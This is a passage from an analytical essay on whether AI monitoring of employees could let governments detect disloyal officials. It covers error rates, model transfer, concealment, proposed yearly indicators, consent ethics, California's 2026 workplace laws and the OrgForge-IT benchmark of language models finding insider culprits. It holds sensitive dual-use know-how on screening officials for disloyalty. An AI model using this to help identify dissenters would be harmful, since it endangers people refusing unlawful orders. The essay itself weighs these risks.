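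Nobody can calculate the error rate of the whole system, because there is no independent list of the movement's followers to compare with the dismissals. Officially, 8,651 soldiers took part in the coup attempt, and the armed forces had dismissed 21,650 officers by April 2021. Even if every participant was dismissed, about 60% of those dismissed had not taken part, but the government was looking for followers of the movement, not just participants.

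The FETÖ-Meter was much cruder than a current language model, which might give less weight to language courses and more to real contacts. But the model's developers would still need a way to find out when it was wrong.

### Why disloyal officials are harder to find

Workplace results may also overstate what a government could do. Resignation is legal, common and rarely shameful, so employers have many past cases for a model to learn from. A failed coup gives a government some labelled examples, but they all come from one plot, and the next plot may involve different people with different motives.

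Fear also changes what people reveal. *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2013) uses a national survey that happened to be under way in Shanghai in September 2006, when the Chinese leadership abruptly dismissed the city's Communist Party chief, Chen Liangyu. Researchers interviewed 119 people in Shanghai before the news and 281 afterwards.

After the purge, people expressed more support for the state when the question was politically sensitive. On less sensitive questions, they reported being less happy and more cynical about the legal system. Jiang and Yang conclude that real support had fallen while people pretended it had risen. Public-sector employees were among the groups that pretended most. A program that rated those employees by their open statements would have scored them as more loyal just as their support declined.

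People in the study guarded their answers about politics but apparently not about their own happiness, so the researchers could detect a citywide change. A government could use the same approach to find a disaffected ministry, but it could not tell which employees were unhappy about the purge. The method also works only while people answer the less sensitive questions honestly.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. A reminder that the government might have access to their online activity lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The reduction was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. A promise that encryption would keep participants' answers confidential had no detectable effect. The participants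 already lived under heavy surveillance, so the experiment measured only the additional caution caused by the reminder.

Neither study varied the severity of the punishment. *The excess burden of tax evasion* (Bayer and Sutter, 2004) did, using a laboratory contest in which taxpayers could put effort into concealing evasion and tax authorities could put effort into detecting it. Both efforts increased with the tax rate but not with the fine, so harsher penalties do not always lead to more concealment, at least when only money is at stake. Together, the studies give good reason to expect officials to hide their views under surveillance, but they do not provide an estimate of how many true cases a monitor would miss as a result.

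People can also hide by making others look guilty. Turkish prosecutors claimed that the Gülen movement had built the redirection to ByLock so that the app's real users would be harder to trace. If so, the movement protected its members by creating thousands of false alerts.

### Whether a model works in another organisation

A government that bought a model trained on company employees would need it to work on officials. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) provides the best evidence on moving a model from one group of people to another. It covers three large employers in Mexico: a consumer goods company, a chain of coffee shops and a retailer. New employees at all three answered the same 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control, and each employer recorded who was still there after 90 days. The employers were not yet using the answers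 in hiring, so the answers could not influence who got a job or how managers treated new employees.

Alidaee and colleagues trained a separate model for each employer. The models had AUCs of 0.86, 0.89 and 0.91 on employees of the same company who were not in the training data, but they did no better than chance at the other companies.

When the researchers applied all three models to the same 172,242 job applications, the rankings had almost nothing in common. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to −0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Differences in how many staff each company kept can't explain this, because they would leave the ranking of employees unchanged. Some of the disagreement was noise, since models trained on two halves of one company's data also agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.45. But the companies also seemed to suit different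 people. Among applicants with middling scores for emotional control, a higher score improved the predicted chance of staying at two of the companies and reduced it at the third.

The three companies were in the same country, used the same questions and predicted the same event. Applying results about a coffee chain's resignations to an army's mutinies would change the country, the questions and the event.

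Results in psychiatry are less extreme. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* tested models on a group of patients from outside the original study. The models still did better than chance, but most struggled to identify the minority who went on to develop psychosis. The paper cites earlier research in which accuracy fell from 85% to 73% in a similar test. In *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications*, a model predicted recovery from depression about as well in another country, but predicted response to treatment less well. Some models therefore still work on a new group, but this can't be assumed without testing them on that group.

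An employer can solve the problem by training a new model on its own staff. Each of the Mexican companies had more than 1,000 employees who had left and whose cases a model could learn from. A ministry with ten disloyal officials, most of them unidentified, would have almost no examples to train a model on and no reliable way to test one built elsewhere.

### The effect of rarity and concealment on the numbers

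The table applies the monitor from the opening example to a harder task. Among 10,000 staff, that monitor flags 90% of true cases and 5% of everyone else.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true cases | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 10 true cases | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 10 true cases, and concealment halves recall | 4.5 | about 500 | 0.9% | 5.5 |
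| The same, with a second, independent check | 3.6 | about 25 | 13% | 6.4 |
| 10 true cases, and the model is no better than chance | 0.5 | about 500 | 0.1% | 9.5 |

The fractions are averages over many ministries of this size. Most of the drop in precision comes from the rarity of disloyal officials, which lowers it from 15% to under 2% even when nobody hides anything. Concealment then halves precision and, more seriously, raises the share of disloyal officials the monitor misses from one in ten to more than half. Those it still catches are probably the careless ones.

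The government then has to decide what to do with about 504 names. Fienberg's committee described this choice for polygraph screening. An agency can stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or spend heavily on investigations to find the few real threats. If each name took one investigator a week, ten investigators would need about a year to get through the list, and they would find at most four or five disloyal officials.

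In the fourth row, a second check cuts the list from 504 names to about 29, few enough for a security service to follow closely. The row assumes that the government compares the names with another source, such as reports from informers, which flags 80% of the remaining true cases and 5% of the innocent people. Employers rarely have a second source this good, so the calculation supports the view that workplace results understate what a government could do.

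But the improvement depends on the two sources making different mistakes. In the FETÖ-Meter, a bank account, a child's school and a trade union membership could all reflect the same social circle, so a loyal officer who belonged to it might fail every check. If the second source wrongly flagged half of the innocent people the first had flagged, about 250 would remain on the list and precision would be 1.4%.

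### Which skills carry over

A workplace result is most likely to carry over if the right answer doesn't depend on whose messages or records the software examines. For example, checking whether two documents give the same launch date is the same task at a company as at a defence ministry. But a sudden drop in messages at a bank may mean that an employee is using a secret phone, while in an army it may mean that a soldier is on leave.

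Large banks read messages at scale every day, and this capability should carry over well to officials. Many governments already keep officials' messages for legitimate reasons. Just Security notes that US agencies must monitor work devices for purposes such as preserving records and countering foreign intelligence. A ministry would still need to test the software on its own jargon, and it would collect few messages from officials who had moved to private phones.

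Governments can probably link records better than employers can. Yaycı's office combined banking, telephone and personnel data with little more than a spreadsheet, and language models can also match documents by meaning. Searching for the source of a known leak therefore carries over to government better than most workplace uses, particularly where an agency logs who opens each file. The main weakness is in linking records to the right person. Banks still have trouble assigning every call to the right trader, and the ByLock records connected thousands of phones to an app that their owners had not chosen to use.

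The reduction in reviewers' work should carry over too, since an AI agent could sort alerts for a secret police force much as it does for a bank. A ruler would then need fewer human watchers, even if the monitoring caught no more people.

The ability to infer hidden intent is much less likely to carry over, and even the workplace evidence for it is weak. *WELD*, which used facial expressions to predict departures, reported an AUC of 0.79 for predicting who would leave. At predicting which of two people would leave sooner, the model was correct about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that much of the earlier result reflected who had stayed long enough to be in the data, rather than emotional changes before departure. A conspirator would also have far more reason than these employees to control their facial expressions.

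An official's first refusal is harder to predict than an employee's resignation. A resignation model can compare an employee with thousands of people who made a similar choice, but officials seldom receive orders that seriously test their loyalty, so there are few similar cases to compare. Their response may also depend on what the order is, who gives it and whether they expect colleagues to obey. An officer who has carried out every order for 20 years may refuse to fire on a crowd, and his record would contain no earlier refusal that could help predict this one.

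Rating whole units by their conditions, as Whole Foods rated its stores, might be easier, but a government would have few past refusals to check the ratings against.

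## A yearly measure and the ethics of gathering it

A yearly measure could track the skills most likely to carry over from employers to governments, such as reading messages at scale and sorting alerts. It would not show how accurately software detects disloyalty, because employers have no reliable way to know which employees are disloyal. It could still give an early warning, because if commercial software began to find far more hidden wrongdoing with far fewer reviewers, the public would have reason to think governments could do the same, even if none said so.

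### Six indicators

The table lists six proposed indicators. The starting value for planted test cases comes from *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), a test in which language models looked for wrongdoers in an artificial company. Three indicators lack a proper starting value, so the table gives the nearest figure for each.

| Indicator | Yearly source | Starting value | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms doing content monitoring | A repeat of the OECD survey | 55% in the US, 8% in Japan, 6% in four European countries (2024) | A rise of five points in Japan or Europe, with the same wording |
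| Precision at a fixed number of alerts | Banks that test new software on old messages | To be set; firms now report about 1% to 10%, each with its own number of alerts | Precision doubles on the same messages |
| Recall on planted test cases | Simulated offices and artificial companies | Two cases out of two (March 2026) | A rise of 20 points on at least 100 cases where the culprit tries to hide |
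| Reviewer hours per thousand people monitored | Surveys of banks | To be set; most banks have 20 or fewer reviewers for written messages | Hours halve while recall holds steady |
| Share of first reviews done by AI | Surveys of banks | To be set; 8% of firms have fully built AI into message surveillance | The share passes 50% |
| Movement to off-channel messaging | Regulators' reviews and anonymous staff surveys | 178 recorded breaches at 11 UK banks in 12 months | A fall, if banks are still looking as hard |

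The thresholds are judgement calls.

Precision should be measured on a fixed number of alerts, because a vendor can usually raise it by sending fewer. If reviewers always open the 1,000 most suspicious messages and 50 are real cases, precision is 5%, and chance would rarely move that by more than about 1.5 percentage points. The test should also use the same messages each year, since more misconduct at the bank would raise precision even if the software hadn't improved. Reviewers would have to read each new program's alerts afresh, because if they relied on the bank's old list of cases, they would count any case the bank had missed as a false alarm.

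Reviewer hours measure how far a ruler still depends on human watchers. Suppose a bank monitors 40,000 people with 20 reviewers who each work 1,800 hours a year. That is 900 hours a year per thousand people, and at the same rate a government with a million officials would need 500 reviewers. If AI let the bank manage with five reviewers, the government would need 125. The count has to include staff at offshore centres and vendors, or a bank could halve its count by outsourcing half the work.

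Off-channel messaging is the hardest indicator to interpret. A rise means that the software captures less of what staff write, but it may also mean that staff think the software works. The number of recorded breaches also depends on how hard a bank looks for them, so it would help to ask staff directly whether they have used a private app for work. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads and tells the truth on tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person has used one. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 points come from heads and the other 10 from the half who told the truth, which means about 20% of staff have used a private app for work.

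### Two hypothetical years

Suppose a survey agency asks managers at 1,000 firms whether they use software to monitor the "content or tone" of messages, and 8% say yes. The next year the agency asks about monitoring "calls or emails" instead, and 17% say yes. A newspaper could report that the share of firms reading employees' messages had doubled.

But the agency asked half of the second year's firms the old question, and 55 of those 500 (11%) said yes. So six points of the nine-percentage-point increase came from the new wording, which also covers logs of who called whom.

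A new law may explain most of the rest. Between the two surveys, the country began requiring employers to tell staff about monitoring, and some managers learned what their security departments were running. When the agency asked, 12 of the 55 said the software had been in place a year earlier without their knowledge. Those 12 are 2.4% of the 500 firms, so the first year's figure should have been about 10.4%.

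| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Calls or emails" | Not asked | 17% |
| "Content or tone" | 8% | 11% |
| "Content or tone", counting software that managers hadn't known about | 10.4% | 11% |

The remaining rise of 0.6 points could easily be chance. Even a real rise would show wider adoption, not better software.

### Sources that add little harm

A survey of managers collects information about a firm's practices and names no employees. Regulators already hold their data, and publishing a total adds little risk as long as it covers enough people. A figure such as "three breaches at director level" could identify someone at a small bank, so a regulator should combine small banks' figures before publishing them.

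Regulators' data could become less accurate if a yearly table embarrasses the banks with the most recorded breaches, because the easiest way for a bank to improve its ranking is to look less hard for breaches. Publishing one total for all banks would weaken that incentive.

### Whether employees can consent

Data from deployed systems would be the most realistic and the hardest to collect ethically. Suppose a bank offers researchers a year of its staff's messages and alerts. The bank can agree for itself, but its employees wrote the messages. Asking each of them for permission isn't enough, because the bank controls their pay and promotion, and someone who declines to join a study of hidden misconduct may worry about looking guilty.

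An outside body could collect the answers and keep them from the employer. Employees could then refuse more safely, but those with the most to hide would probably refuse most often, and leaving them out could make the software look better than it is. Clients and relatives who wrote to the employees would still not have consented.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to do if a newer program found a real wrongdoer whom the bank had missed. Reporting the person would turn the study into an investigation, but if they kept quiet, they might be covering up a fraud.

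A defensible study would use only messages that the law already requires the bank to review, keep them on the bank's systems and release only totals. It would tell staff beforehand about any exception for serious crimes. It would not score anyone's attitudes, because the harm to an employee whom the software wrongly labels disloyal is hard to justify with a slightly better statistic.

### Where monitoring data already go

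Consent also means little if people cannot find out who receives their data. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) reports an investigation of nine widely used products by investigators from four universities. Their summary, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*, lists Hubstaff and Monitask, whose activity scores were mentioned earlier, among the nine.

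*Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) explains that the researchers signed up as an employer, installed each product, logged in as a worker and recorded what the software sent out. All nine products sent identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to other companies. The team counted 121 instances in a single session, with recipients that included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The products also sent information about online activity, such as the pages a worker visited, to 145 outside web domains, with each product contacting between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine could track a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background.

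Seven of the nine companies named no recipients in their privacy policies or other public documents, and the other two named only some of those the researchers observed. Managers had no special protection, since 76 of the 121 instances involved the manager's account.

Some of this sharing may be mundane, since the recipients include a payment processor and a customer-service company, which may need some of the data to do their jobs. The test could not track what any recipient did with the data. The investigators' summary mentions "hundreds of outside companies", but the 145 domains probably belong to fewer than 145 companies, since some, such as google.com and googletagmanager.com, have the same owner.

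The investigators conclude that "notice and consent" has failed and that lawmakers should ban the sale and sharing of workers' data outright. This finding also gives researchers a reason not to create another copy of real employees' records. The investigators' method is worth imitating because it produced concrete numbers about commercial products without monitoring any real employees, and a team could repeat it every year.

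### What California's new laws could make visible

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed four workplace technology laws, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and another requires employers to disclose when AI causes mass layoffs. The other two, SB 947 and AB 1883, are relevant to loyalty monitoring, but neither was in force at the start of December 2026. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). AB 1883 sets no date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule, described in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

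Under SB 947, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the output with the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files or interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data.

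This could produce an approximate precision figure. If reviewers corroborated 70 of 100 recommendations to discipline someone, the estimate would be 70%. True precision would probably be lower, because reviewers know what the software concluded and may check it only against the same data. But SB 947 does not require employers to count these decisions or publish anything, and the notice goes only to the disciplined person. A union could collect its members' notices and learn which employers use such systems, but not how many people the software cleared or missed.

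Legislators and the governor blocked several provisions that would have revealed more. An earlier draft of SB 947 gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but the final version gives them only a description (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). Workers also lost the right to sue under the bill, and amendments removed the same right from AB 1883 (California Hospital Association, *Bill Tracker*), so there will probably be fewer court records to study. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a predecessor of SB 947, partly over its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported. In 2026 he vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects staff (Merchant, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026). Of these provisions, the union notice would have been the most useful for tracking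 how governments monitor officials.

SB 947 does apply to state and local government, and one of its bans comes close to addressing loyalty. It bars employers from using an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, call the provision unique. Read literally, though, it forbids only prediction followed by punishment, so an employer that scored its staff on how likely they were to join a union, and then just watched the high scorers, might not break it.

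AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer a person's emotional state, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). The ban could distort the first indicator in the table, because Californian firms may switch off software that judges the tone of messages. Both laws also exempt some defence and national security work under federal rules or contracts, which is where loyalty monitoring is most likely. The first year of data may also be poor, since KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026) reports that it is unclear how many employers realise the rules may cover software they already use.

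In *Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report, a coalition of research and labour organisations calls for more disclosure. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, the report's evidence comes from 25 workers in fields such as healthcare, warehousing and software. The report names dozens of monitoring platforms and includes cases of workers who lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. Twenty-five accounts cannot show how common such experiences are, and the coalition is campaigning for new laws. But one of its demands is that workers have a right to know when and how their employer uses such software. Researchers could then ask employees what their employer's notice said instead of what they suspect.

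Bussewitz notes that New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine already require employers to tell staff about monitoring. Such notices could improve a count of the firms that monitor staff, but they don't help measure how accurate the monitoring is, because that requires cases where somebody knows the truth.

### Volunteers with secret roles

One way to know which workers are disloyal is to assign them that role. Suppose 200 paid volunteers spend a week in a simulated office, processing invented permits by email and chat. The researchers secretly ask 20 of them to pass a document to an outsider and promise a bonus to those who escape detection. They give another 20 a harmless secret, such as planning a surprise party, so that a program cannot do well by flagging everyone who seems furtive. All 200 agree to the monitoring beforehand and know that some colleagues have secret roles. Afterwards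 the researchers can calculate recall and precision exactly, then delete the messages.

The office could even rehearse a collective refusal. A few volunteers would secretly agree to reject an order from the manager, and would have to sound out others without the software detecting it.

Volunteers can leave without losing a career, so their consent is much freer than an employee's. But the exercise is less realistic, because they risk a bonus where an official may risk prison, and a week is too short for a real grievance to develop. With only 20 leakers, a program that catches 70% on average would catch anywhere from 10 to 18 in most runs, so a yearly comparison would need several such offices.

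### An artificial company with two culprits

Artificial companies are cheaper and put no participants at risk. In OrgForge-IT, an ordinary program sets every fact, such as who logged in and when, and language models only write the text of messages. Researchers therefore know who is guilty. The records cover 51 simulated days and contain 2,904 entries, 106 of which are part of the wrongdoing.

There are three wrongdoers. Jordan carelessly leaves a password in some code. Tasha, who is disgruntled, writes passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' files and logs in at odd hours. Jax copies files in bulk, moves them out of the company and deliberately keeps his messages neutral. He also tricks a colleague, Chris, over the phone, and soon afterwards a stranger's device logs in to Chris's account.

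Flynt had each of ten language models read the records a week at a time and pick out anyone with at least two suspicious signs. Each model then examined those people's full records and gave a verdict. A separate check handled careless mistakes like Jordan's, so the main results cover only Tasha and Jax.

| Models | Culprits found | Innocent people in the verdicts | False alarms among 48 innocent staff before the wrongdoing began |
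|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Devstral 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Coder | 2 of 2 | 1 | About 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 | 39 |

Chris was the innocent person each time. Eight models identified the phone call and the strange login but still classified him as a suspect. The two that cleared him did so on the grounds that the login came from a type of device he never used, while he was working normally on his own device. A security service that used one of the other eight might punish a conspirator's victims along with the conspirator.

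Perfect recall on two culprits is weak evidence. A program that caught each culprit only half the time would still find both in one run out of four. Testing ten models doesn't provide 20 independent cases, because they all faced the same two people. Since every model got a perfect score, the test can't show improvement next year.

The test was also easier than real detection because some records labelled logins as coming from an unusual address, and the last stage of Jax's theft included a pointer back to the first. In an organisation of 10,000 staff with 10 culprits, a false-alarm rate of one in 48 would put about 208 innocent people on the initial list.

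Tasha, a resentful employee who snoops, is the most revealing case for loyalty monitoring because she steals nothing. The benchmark still counts her as a true case and credits a model for flagging her. A ministry could define its own true cases just as broadly.

Flynt also found a case in which a difference in wording looked like a difference in capability. When the instructions no longer listed the official names for each behaviour, the models described the behaviours in their own words and the scoring program gave them no credit. Claude Opus 4.6 identified Chris as a victim of the phone trick, yet the program marked it as having missed the trick. Comparisons between artificial companies are also unreliable. Flynt cites results in which existing detection methods averaged 0.99 on an older dataset and 0.83 on a newer one called ChimeraLog, on a scale that combines precision and recall. The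 scores fell because the newer test was harder.

A yearly version would need at least 100 culprits spread over many artificial companies. Some companies should contain no culprit, and others should contain people who complain bitterly but do nothing wrong. The organisers could keep part of the test unchanged to allow comparisons between years, and keep that part secret so that developers cannot train on it.

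### What to publish and what to withhold

Flynt publicly released the simulator, the data and the scoring program, in formats that commercial security products can read. Companies that want to stop data theft can use them and outsiders can check the results, but a secret police force could also download them.

The main objection to a public measure is that it would help governments that want to monitor their officials' loyalty. A government could use published accuracy figures to see which approach works without running its own tests, and could use a ranking of products to choose what to buy. The usual reply is that sellers already measure their products privately. A government that wants to buy one can ask for a trial, so secrecy would mostly keep the figures from legislators, journalists and the officials being monitored.

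The reply is only partly right. Sellers exaggerate, and a sceptical ruler has no easy way to tell by how much. An independent test that confirmed a seller's claims would be more useful to him than any brochure. Publication would help a large security service least, because it could run its own tests without asking anyone's consent. Publication would mainly help smaller governments that lack the skill to test what they buy.

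The results also affect officials directly, because believing that monitoring works deters people whether or not it does. A report that software misses 80% of hidden leakers might embolden officials who would otherwise stay silent, while a report that it catches 90% might frighten them, which would help the ruler. Publishing only the reassuring results would not avoid this, because readers would soon assume that a year without a published result meant a bad one. The organisers should therefore fix the rules for publication before they see any results.

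A sensible rule would require researchers to publish the totals for each indicator, the margin of error, the number of innocent people flagged and enough of the method for readers to judge it. It would also require them to withhold the labelled messages, the exact instructions given to the models, the names of the best products and the clues that identified culprits. Those details help someone building a system much more than they help the public. Since outsiders could not then check everything, a few independent reviewers with no stake in selling or using such software should see the full results.

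The organisers should also consider misuse when choosing test cases. Companies already try to detect theft, fraud and leaks of a planted document, so testing for these gives a government little that it could not buy. But a large, realistic set of messages from people plotting to disobey an unlawful order would give governments labelled examples they now lack, and even a private copy could leak. Any simulation of such a refusal should therefore be small, and the researchers should delete its messages once they have counted the results.
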